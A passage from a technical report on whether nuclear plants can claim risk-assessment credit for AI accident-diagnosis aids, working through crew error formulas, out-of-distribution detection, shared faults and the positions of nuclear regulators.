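Separate software does not make the protection system independent of the aid if both use the same sensor. One fault can then give both wrong data, much as the shared valve disabled both pumps in the tube rupture example. The aid also must not be able to block a shutdown or change a limit. NAMAC's discrepancy check would not qualify as independent protection because it relies on the same networks that produce the advice, so its shutdown signal is useful only as an extra. NAMAC's developers do not generally intend it to replace conventional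 control and guidance, though they mention this as an option for very small reactors operated remotely.

Separating the aid from the protection system can't prevent a crew from following bad advice to override a safety system. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because the water level in the pressuriser was misleadingly high. An aid that misinterpreted the same level could advise a crew to do the same, and the protection system could do little to stop them. A plant could guard against this by requiring evidence from outside the aid before anyone reduces emergency cooling on its advice.

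## Putting detection and fallback into a plant risk model

An advisory aid, its detector and the fallback affect a PRA's results mainly by changing the crew's human error probabilities. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) notes that researchers usually study human error and AI failure separately. An analyst therefore has to combine the two. The simplest way is to take one action, such as stopping the leak after a tube rupture, and work out how often the crew would fail at it in each situation the aid could create.

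### The formula for one crew action

The calculation needs six numbers:

- s is the chance that the sequence, when it occurs, is out-of-distribution for the aid.
- d is the chance that the detector rejects the aid's output in that case.
- a is the chance that the detector rejects the output when the sequence is familiar.
- h_good, h_wrong and h_fallback are the crew's error probabilities with good advice, with wrong advice and after a rejection.

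In a familiar sequence, the crew gets good advice with probability 1 − a and otherwise uses the fallback. In an unfamiliar one, it gets wrong advice with probability 1 − d and otherwise uses the fallback. Weighting the two cases by how likely they are gives

P = (1 − s)[(1 − a)h_good + a·h_fallback] + s[(1 − d)h_wrong + d·h_fallback].

Both parts of this approach have precedents. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) splits the error rate of doctors reading breast X-rays by whether a computer aid had marked the right features. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) splits the failure probability of a machine-learning component by whether it is being used within its intended scope.

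Take these illustrative values: h_good = 0.002, h_wrong = 0.1, h_fallback = 0.015, a = 0.05 and d = 0.9. Without the aid, the crew fails with probability 0.01. The fallback value is higher than that because a crew that loses its aid partway through may do worse than one that never had it. Then

familiar sequence: 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.015 = 0.00265

unfamiliar sequence: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.0235

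P = 0.00265 + 0.02085s.

At s = 0.3, P is 0.0089, a small improvement on 0.01. In the earlier tube rupture example, this would lower a total core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ by about 0.2%. At s = 0.5, P is 0.0131, so the crew would do better without the aid. The break-even point is near s = 0.35.

The table shows P for other combinations of s and d. The lowest detection rate, 0.088, is the one SCOPE achieved on moderator dilution.

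| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0064 | 0.0088 |
| d = 0.9 | 0.0047 | 0.0089 | 0.0131 |
| d = 0.5 | 0.0081 | 0.0191 | 0.0301 |
| d = 0.088 | 0.0116 | 0.0296 | 0.0476 |

With d at 0.088 and s at 0.3, the crew fails about three times as often as it would without the aid. Once s exceeds about 0.6, the aid isn't justified even with a perfect detector, because after every correct rejection the crew still performs worse than if it had never had the aid.

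The detector is well worth having at these values. Without it, P at s = 0.3 would be 0.0314. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring a monitor's safety gain, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost by using it. Here the detector's safety gain is s·d·(h_wrong − h_fallback) = 0.023, and false rejections add (1 − s)·a·(h_fallback − h_good) = 0.0005 to P. False rejections reduce safety as well as availability because the crew loses good advice during an accident. If s were below about 0.8%, they would do more harm than the detector prevented.

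### Which inputs matter and which have data

The next table varies one input at a time from the illustrative values, with s = 0.3 except where s itself varies. The ranges are also illustrative.

| Input | Range | Resulting P | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 to 0.088 | 0.0064 to 0.0296 | A few withheld families of simulated accidents |
| s | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0047 to 0.0131 | Mostly judgement |
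| h_wrong | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.0074 to 0.0149 | Studies of doctors and pilots |
| h_fallback | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.0074 to 0.0135 | No direct measurements |
| h_good | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.0082 to 0.0102 | Simulator trials could supply it |
| a | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.0085 to 0.0094 | Calibration on simulated known accidents |

The false-rejection rate has the best data but matters least. At s = 0.3, about 79% of the crew's failures come from the 30% of cases that are unfamiliar. The detector has to catch at least 86% of these unfamiliar cases for the aid to break even, and SCOPE averaged about 82% over its five withheld families.

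The human error values are also less certain than they look. Wen lists typical failure probabilities from the process industries: 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress and 0.1 for an operator's response to alarms. A tube rupture involves trained people responding to alarms, so an analyst could defend either value as the unaided figure. Strigini and colleagues add that a person given wrong advice may perform better or worse than a person given none, so an analyst can't use the unaided figure for h_wrong.

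The formula also treats all accepted advice in familiar sequences as good. If 2% of that advice were wrong, and h_good did not already allow for those errors, P at s = 0.3 would rise to 0.0102 and the gain would disappear.

The value of d can change when the AI tool changes, even if the detector stays the same, so it is also a mistake to treat d as a fixed property of the detector. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor braked if its laser sensor detected an impending collision. They compared five stages of the network's training in 2,400 scenarios, using the same monitor throughout. Between the second and fifth stages, in the lightest traffic, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the share of those crashes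 that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%, because the crashes the improved network still caused were harder to prevent. With the monitor on, the crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre.

Reusing the monitor's old success rate would have understated the new crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels. The car still drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. The same could happen to a nuclear aid. If retraining on more accidents lowered s from 0.3 to 0.25 but left only the subtler accidents unfamiliar, so that d fell from 0.9 to 0.8, P would rise from 0.0089 to 0.0100. The owner would have to measure d again after each retraining.

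### Why s is the hardest to estimate

A plant does not have a single value of s. Each sequence has its own, and it depends on the aid's training data as well as on the plant. An analyst can build part of it from known causes. Suppose that 5% of tube ruptures happen at a power level missing from the training data, 4% come with a failed instrument, 8% with an equipment failure the aid has never seen and 10% with an unusual crew action. If these are independent,

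s = 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.24.

Plant records and the PRA could support some of these figures, but the list leaves out differences between the simulator and the plant, and anything else the analyst didn't think of. If the omitted causes affect another 10% of cases, s rises to 0.32. The value of s based on known causes is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

The ruptures that lead to core damage are also likely to be less familiar than the average rupture, because they involve more failures. Suppose that 90% of ruptures are simple, with s = 0.1, and 10% come with another equipment failure, with s = 0.8. The average s is 0.17, which gives P = 0.0062 and appears to earn the aid substantial credit. Now suppose the backup water supply is ten times as likely to fail in the complicated ruptures. Weighted by their contribution to core damage, the average becomes

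s = (0.9 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.47,

and P becomes 0.0124. The aid would help in most tube ruptures and still raise the frequency of core damage.

Kläs and colleagues faced the same problem with a network that recognises stop signs on German roads. They say that the probability of out-of-scope use usually cannot be estimated from statistics alone, and that expert estimates should be pessimistic. In their example, the network may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. They put out-of-scope use, such as driving in France, at 0.05% and assume that the network always fails there, which takes up a quarter of the 0.2% limit. They also let the estimate rise over time, since signs and streets change, as instruments and equipment do at a plant. Their worst-case assumption fits within the limit because out-of-scope use is so rare, whereas s is 600 times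 as large in the tube rupture example.

Accidents missing from the PRA are harder still. An accident that nobody foresaw is probably out-of-distribution for the aid, so its s is close to 1, but the PRA has no sequence in which to count the harm. Suppose such accidents occur once in 100,000 reactor years and a crew failure leads to core damage one time in ten. With the same error probabilities as before, the aid raises the crew's error from 0.01 to 0.0235 and adds

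10⁻⁵ × 0.0135 × 0.1 = 1.35 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor year.

This would cancel about two-thirds of the risk reduction in the tube rupture sequence at s = 0.3. An aid credited in many sequences would give a larger total reduction, but the PRA would still include its benefits in the listed accidents and omit its harm in unlisted ones.

### When one fault misleads the aid, the detector and the crew

The formula has no term for a fault that affects everything at once. If a sensor fails and makes one accident look like another, the aid may name the wrong accident, the detector may accept the answer because the readings look familiar, and the crew may see the same false reading on its own display. Let c be the probability of such a shared fault and h_c the crew's error probability when it happens. Then

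P_total = (1 − c)P + c·h_c.

With c = 0.01 and h_c = 0.5, 0.0089 becomes 0.0138. An unaided crew would also see the failed sensor's reading, so a fair comparison includes the fault in both cases. If an unaided crew fails 20% of the time with that sensor, its total is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0119. The aided total is higher because the aid appears to confirm the false reading. A shared fault in about one accident in 275 is enough to cancel the aid's gain. P_total can't fall below c·h_c, which is 0.005 in this example, however good the aid and detector become.

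Estimating c is difficult. For digital control systems, Shorthill and colleagues use a model in which the components in a group fail either independently or all together. The analyst grades the group's defences in seven areas, including testing and input similarity, and the grades determine what fraction of the failure probability is shared. That fraction is 0.76 for the weakest grades in their table and 0.00076 for the strongest. Input similarity carries almost a third of the weight.

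That model covers software, so applying it to a crew is questionable, but it gives a rough idea of the range. If a key sensor fails in 2% of tube ruptures, c could be from 1.5% to 0.0015%, depending on grades that rest largely on judgement. A separately developed detector is not necessarily independent either. Shorthill and colleagues describe a case from 1990 in which mathematics programs from different companies, written in different languages, produced the same wrong results.

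Even without a shared fault, redundant parts do worse than independence predicts when their failure probabilities vary with operating conditions, as Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Suppose half of the unfamiliar accidents are obvious and half are subtle:

| | Detector misses | Crew fails with wrong advice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious accidents | 1% | 2% | 0.0002 |
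| Subtle accidents | 19% | 18% | 0.0342 |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 0.0172 |

The averages match the values in the worked example. Their product is 0.01, but the true average of the products is 0.0172. The difference, 0.0072, is the covariance between the two quantities. It raises P at s = 0.3 from 0.0089 to 0.0111, so the aid now does harm even though its average scores are unchanged. Strigini and colleagues derive a similar term for the X-ray readers. An analyst can calculate the covariance only from separate results for each kind of accident.

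Using the same aid at many plants creates a different kind of dependence. Suppose an aid has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in one kind of accident. If 20 reactors use separately developed aids with independent flaws, two will be affected on average. If all 20 use the same aid, there is a 90% chance that none is affected and a 10% chance that all are. The expected number is the same, so a PRA for a single plant would not show the difference.

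Something similar can happen inside one PRA. Under NRC guidance on uncertainty, when the same data support the probabilities of several events, the analyst has to treat those uncertainties as correlated. Suppose a sequence contains two crew actions that rely on the same aid, and the error probability of each is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.03. The average is 0.016, and squaring it gives 0.00026 as the probability of both errors. But both actions have the same true error probability, so the correct average is (0.002² + 0.03²)/2 = 0.00045, or 77% higher.

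### Ways to handle the ignorance

The NRC guidance distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, and the formula has all three. The spread in h_good is parameter uncertainty. The choice to treat every accepted output in an unfamiliar accident as wrong introduces model uncertainty. Accidents missing from the PRA are a source of completeness uncertainty.

Using bounding values is the most cautious response, if the bounds are valid. The earlier count of SCOPE's withheld families gave an upper bound of about 66% on the share of unknown families missed, and even that was optimistic. Setting d = 0.34 to match makes P about 0.023 at s = 0.3, so the aid gets no credit. The only bound on s that needs no judgement is 1, which also rules out credit. For the unaided crew's error probability, the cautious choice is a low value. Analysts may choose a high one to be safe, but if they set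 it at 0.02, even the aid with s = 0.5 appears to help. The guidance also warns that bounding works only for omissions the analyst knows about.

Sensitivity cases are more informative because they show where the answer changes. They understate the risk when the analyst starts from a favourable case and varies one input at a time. From s = 0.3 and d = 0.9, raising s to 0.5 adds 0.004 to P, and lowering d to 0.5 adds 0.010. Doing both adds 0.021, more than the two separate increases combined, because there are more unfamiliar accidents and the detector misses more of them. The cases also have no probabilities attached, so a table with mostly good outcomes is not evidence that a good outcome is likely.

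An analyst can put probability distributions on s and d, and many of the NRC's acceptance guidelines then compare the mean result with a limit. Using the mean can hide most of what the analyst doesn't know. If s is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and d is 0.9, the mean of P is 0.0089, the same as if s were known to be 0.3. Yet there is a 41% chance that s is above the break-even point and the aid does harm. Extending the range of s to 1 would raise the mean to 0.0131, so the conclusion depends on an upper limit that nobody has measured.

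The mean also depends on whether s and d vary together. Suppose two cases are equally likely, one with s = 0.1 and d = 0.98 and the other with s = 0.5 and d = 0.82. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.9, but the mean of P is 0.0103, so the gain disappears. This pattern is plausible because a simulator that represents accidents badly would make more real accidents unfamiliar and would also test the detector poorly.

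The most defensible option is to limit credit to conditions in which someone has tested the aid, such as full power with all its instruments working. But the aid still affects the crew outside those conditions. If 70% of ruptures fall inside the tested range and the analyst uses the unaided value of 0.01 for the rest, P is 0.0049. The true figure in the worked example is 0.0089, because in the other 30% the aid either gives the crew wrong advice or withdraws its advice.

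The plant can fix much of this by switching the aid off outside the tested range. Kläs and colleagues think it questionable to give a learned out-of-scope detector any numerical credit, although they recommend using one as a last line of defence. They do credit simple checks of a known limit. In the stop-sign example, the car uses its satellite position to detect that it has left Germany. If half of the out-of-scope cases are abroad and the check catches 99% of those, the analyst can claim an overall detection rate of 49.5%.

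At a plant, the power level and the list of equipment out of service could play the same role. Suppose such checks switch off the aid before the accident in 25% of ruptures, and another 5% are unfamiliar for reasons nobody listed. With no credit for the learned detector in that 5%,

P = 0.70 × 0.00265 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0094.

This is a gain of only 6%, but it no longer depends on an estimate of d. It does depend on the unlisted share being 5%. If that share were 6%, with the extra percentage point taken from the familiar cases, P would be 0.0103. The calculation also assumes that the checks work every time and that a crew used to the aid performs as well without it as a crew that never had it. A check made before the accident also cannot catch an instrument that fails during it.

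A plant could instead claim no credit for the aid and rest its safety case on conventional systems, which Bye describes as a way to use AI without relying on it. This is cautious only if the aid doesn't make crew errors more likely. At s = 0.5, the crew's true error probability would be 0.0131 while the PRA still used 0.01. So the plant would still need an estimate of P, or at least good evidence that P is no higher than the unaided figure.

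For omissions nobody has recognised, the NRC guidance relies on other measures, such as safety margins and a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Monitoring many reactors could soon check *a*, but tube ruptures are too rare for it to reveal much about *s* or *d*.

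## What regulators and risk analysts have said about the evidence needed

An owner who wants PRA credit for an aid has to convince a regulator that figures such as s and d are sound. The closest thing to a shared regulatory position is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published in September 2024. It sets out principles for developers, plant owners and regulators. According to a disclaimer, these are neither requirements nor guidance, and each regulator can still reject a use that another has accepted.

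### Four regions and a missing number

The three regulators classify AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how autonomous the system is.

| Effect of an AI failure | People decide with the AI's help | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Possibly significant | Region 3, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

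Even a system that seems unimportant can raise risk indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and the resulting reactor shutdowns put extra demands on the safety systems. A PRA would show the additional trips as a higher frequency of initiating events.

Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether there is reasonable time to verify the AI's output before acting on it; in region 4 there may not be. In the EBR-II pump slowdown, a diagnosis aid would effectively be in region 4 because the crew would have had about 43 seconds after the diagnosis, although an aid that only advises would seem to belong in region 3. The regulators write that in region 4, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to make up for its failure. Because the region can change with the accident, an owner would need to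 classify an aid separately for each accident sequence, as it would for risk credit. The regulators do not go into this much detail, and they add that they make no claims in their chart about how to quantify the risk.

They prefer simple technology because engineers can analyse how it fails. Sometimes that means not using AI at all. Where AI is worth having, they suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology, so that an unknown AI failure cannot cause harm. For example, a conventional system can restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range. This works well if the output is a valve position. It helps much less with a diagnosis, because "coolant pipe break" is always a permissible answer, whether or not it's true.

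For a PRA, the regulators' most important statement is that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Kläs and colleagues had already published a method for a network that recognises stop signs, and a set of independent tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate in the tested conditions. There is still no method that regulators accept and that also covers untested conditions. The regulators doubt that testing alone can provide significant assurance for most AI systems, because these systems have too many internal states. They conclude that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI. An owner who followed this advice could make a good safety case and still get no credit for the AI aid, since the evidence would concern the systems around it.

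The regulators also warn that an AI system may perform badly when its inputs differ greatly from those in training and testing. They suggest automatic monitoring for data drift, in which operating data no longer resemble the training data, and for model drift, in which the model no longer represents the process. This monitoring suits ageing sensors but would do little in a rare accident, which may end before anyone can gather enough data to confirm a drift, let alone retrain the model.

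For failures, they say a designer should work out in advance how the crew or the AI recognises that a person has to step in, how the handover works, and when control can go back to the AI. They suggest alarms for questionable performance and training in how to spot AI failures. They don't specify how fast a handover must be or how well the crew must perform afterwards, so they give an analyst no value for h_fallback.

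### The US gap assessment

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024. On a web page last updated in November 2026, the NRC describes its regulatory framework as generally sufficient, with some areas where more guidance may help.

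According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides. Many arise because a guide assumes that a person will do the work. The regulations themselves seldom specify how to do a calculation, but they do require models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well a metal resists cracking) to be based on physics. A purely learned model would presumably not qualify in those cases.

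The institute comes close to recommending a detector and a fallback in its advice on fail-safe design. It says AI systems should identify inputs very different from the data used in development, identify anomalous outputs, and stop errors from spreading. The advice sets no limit on missed detections, so an owner could follow it with a detector that misses most unfamiliar accidents.

In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) lists the institute's six recommendations to the NRC. Four call for new guidance, one of them on systematic testing and documentation to cover rare events. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. It preferred various kinds of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all AI. Its least favoured options included new rules, reliance on consensus standards and no change. The group recommended that each technical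 area choose its own form of guidance, starting with specific uses such as online monitoring. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

Much of the later activity concerns other uses of AI. The NRC is working with French and German partners on language tools for regulators, and the American part deals with classifying reports of past events. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence". According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 prompted the change, and both terms refer to the same technologies.

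### What NRC staff and reviewers learned by trying it

NRC staff have also built a diagnosis system to learn what such tools can do. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) used a full-scope simulator of a boiling water reactor. They trained an autoencoder on about four hours of steady full-power operation to detect abnormal conditions. They trained a second network to identify six faults in the pumps that circulate water through the core. Both networks used seven readings: reactor power, and the flow and two seal pressures for each of two pumps.

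The pair detected all 27 test faults, in 7.4 seconds on average, and named each one correctly. All 27 were of the six kinds in the training data. The staff then simulated a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, and the autoencoder could not distinguish it from normal operation. Training a new classifier on examples of the leak didn't solve the problem, and it also affected how the classifier handled the original six faults. Villarreal and colleagues think that the seven readings did not capture the leak's effects. If so, the system needs another instrument, and more training data of the same kind would not help. Their report does not represent an NRC position, but it gives the agency its own example of perfect test results that did not carry over to a new fault.

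*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a rehearsal of a safety review, in which Argonne National Laboratory wrote a mock application and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. The software under review monitors a system that purifies liquid sodium. It compares measurements with a physics model and ranks the faults that could explain any difference.

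The reviewers first used a checklist with four levels to decide whether the application was ready for review. On performance, for instance, the top level requires tests with the end user and strong estimates of uncertainty. They then asked for more information, including:

- how accuracy varies with each input
- what happens when a faulty sensor is removed
- how to check whether the software's uncertainty estimates are right
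- how to set the detection threshold
- what performance the software must reach before deployment

Answers to the first two would help an analyst estimate s, the chance that a sequence is out-of-distribution for the aid. The last matters most for credit. Vilim and colleagues say the required accuracy should follow from the effect on system safety, but they leave that work for the future. The tube rupture calculation is a small example of this approach, since it gave the minimum detection rate at which the aid breaks even. The team presented a draft of its full report in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

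An NRC report from February 2026 explores using risk results to decide how closely to examine monitoring software. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, describes a graded approach with four factors: the equipment's importance to risk, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, what its failure could lead to, and how proven the technology is. Under this approach the PRA would influence the review of the software, whereas risk credit requires the software's performance to change the PRA.

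At the same meeting as Iyengar, Giancarlo Lenci of the diagnostics company Metroscope proposed a similar idea, an auditable package of evidence that would let demonstrated diagnostic performance update the inputs to risk models and remove unwarranted conservatism. The company puts the reliability of its steam-cycle diagnoses at 90% and says that plants have about five performance-related faults a month. At about 60 cases a year, the owner of a single plant could check the reliability figure against experience fairly quickly. The same approach would not work for tube ruptures, which are far too rare.

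### Britain and the international projects

ONR commissioned a more technical analysis from the safety consultancy Adelard. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard argues that a learned system's training data are in effect its specification, because developers tend to use AI when they cannot write down the right answer for every input. An accident missing from the data is then also missing from the specification. Adelard expects surprising behaviour to be more likely on inputs that the data represent poorly, such as those produced when other components fail. The accident sequences in a PRA produce many such inputs.

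British policy requires computer-based safety systems to show production excellence, which means good practice at every stage of development, and to undergo a thorough assessment by people independent of the developers. Adelard would expect an AI system to meet both requirements, but sees problems with each. There is little settled good practice for developing AI, and following it may not prevent or remove faults, because nobody can trace how a design choice leads to a particular output. Independent assessors often have to test a trained model as a black box, and they can't safely assume that it behaves well between test cases. Adelard therefore recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component itself.

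ONR has also tried "sandboxing", in which regulators and companies work through a possible application together before anyone deploys it. Its latest project covered two systems that interpret images or video (ONR, 2026), so it provides little evidence about accident diagnosis.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, runs a similar international project called RegLab, in cooperation with the IAEA's innovation network for operating plants. It is due to run from March 2025 to September 2027, according to OECD NEA's *International Regulatory Sandbox* (2025). The first cycle considered a hypothetical tool that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Participants wanted data sets to be representative as well as large, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They also concluded that explaining an AI system's output is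 not enough when the safety stakes are high, so plants still need several independent layers of protection.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. A plant can enforce a boundary on power level or equipment status with a simple check, like those Kläs and colleagues were willing to credit. It's much harder to draw a boundary around "accidents like those in the training data", which is what a learned detector tries to do. Participants also suggested using fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output.

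CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that standards for nuclear AI did not give enough assurance where failure would have serious consequences, and that consensus standards specific to nuclear AI were unlikely soon. Adelard lists several newer general documents, including ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety, but warns that any definition of good practice may quickly go out of date.

### What is binding and what is advice

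These organisations have mostly published advice. The table separates this advice from the existing requirements they mention, and shows what an owner seeking credit would still have to settle.

| Issue | Existing requirement | Recommendation | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety case | Licensees must show that they adequately control risks | Start from existing standards and deal with the gaps (CNSC, ONR and NRC) | What evidence is enough for a learned component |
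| Unfamiliar inputs | None specific to AI | Detect them and fail safely (Southwest Research Institute); set tight boundaries (RegLab) | How many misses are acceptable |
| Rare events | None specific to AI | Test for them systematically (Southwest Research Institute) | Which events, and how many tests |
| Loss of the aid | General rules on crew training and qualification | Plan the handover and train for AI failures (CNSC, ONR and NRC) | How quickly and how well the crew must recover |
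| Required accuracy | None specific to AI | Derive it from the effect on system safety (Vilim and colleagues) | How to estimate the accuracy achieved in a real accident |

None of these documents grants or forbids PRA credit for a learned component. A regulator could still grant credit in an individual licensing decision. Regulators have probably had little occasion to do so, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status report on regulatory criteria* describes AI use at nuclear plants as focused on applications that are not safety-related.

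### Where analysts would rest the safety claim

Risk analysts disagree about how much a safety case should rely on an AI component. Bye discusses a proposal by R. Winther, *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. On this view, a plant can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe, as long as the safety claim rests on conventional systems. Bye's example is a learned controller that regulates the level of a tank in the chemical industry. Engineers can limit its inputs and outputs, which lets them test it for its intended use, and a backup safety system can deal with the consequences if it fails.

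This is hard to apply to an advisory aid because its output goes to a crew, which can do far more than open or close one valve and, as at Three Mile Island, can override the backup. A supporter of Winther's approach could reply that the plant can restrict what the crew may do on the aid's advice alone, and that the owner then only has to show that the aid does no harm. That claim is easier to support, but it would still take a great many simulator sessions. In the tube rupture example, 299 representative crew trials without a failure would support an error probability below 0.01, the unaided figure, compared with 1,497 for 0.002.

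Chen, Bao and Dinh place more trust in the AI, but one prediction at a time. They argue that a network's average accuracy is weak evidence about the case in front of the crew, whereas similar cases in the training data are direct evidence. Their LADDR method uses such cases to score each prediction. However, the stored cases come from a simulator and share its mistakes. The method could still be defended as mainly a way to reject predictions, since one with no similar cases behind it lacks support however good the simulator is. That is a good reason to withhold advice from the crew but a weaker basis for risk credit, which depends on the accepted predictions being right.

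Bye argues that safety requirements should depend on who uses a system's output and for what purpose, whatever technology is inside the system, and that the developer should still have to verify the development process and validate the complete system. Bye does distinguish language models, which can generate false information, from many other machine-learning models, which can to some extent be treated like ordinary deterministic software because they give the same output for the same input. However, this repeatability offers little reassurance in an unfamiliar accident, because a deterministic network that gives a wrong diagnosis will repeat it every time.

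Adelard's analysis raises a more serious problem for Bye's position, because established ways of verifying software assume a complete specification and a traceable design, and a learned model has neither. Bye could reply that the required level of safety can stay the same while the methods of demonstrating it change. That seems right for the final requirement, such as a maximum failure rate, but harder to defend for requirements on the development process. The reply also has a drawback for owners, who get no credit for the aid unless their evidence is as strong as they would need for a conventional system.

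Bye also asks whether analysts can assess the AI by itself or should treat the crew and the AI as one system, and leaves the question open. The case for one system is that the crew's errors depend on the AI's. Bye points out that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right, so analysts cannot predict what the crew will do by testing the software alone. Bye also suggests that AI may add no new failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation, because the human role matters more than how engineers built the AI. In that case, existing human reliability methods that start from the human role would still work.

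The main argument against relying on joint tests is that the 1,497 trials needed to support an error probability of 0.002 would cover only one version of the aid, with crews trained in one way, in one kind of accident. The trials would also not show whether a failure came from the aid, the detector or the crew, so analysts could not adjust the result after the aid was retrained. They could avoid much of this problem by using joint trials only for the numbers that depend on people. If crews given wrong advice fail about one time in ten, 100 trials would measure that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Analysts would still need separate tests of the software to estimate s and d.
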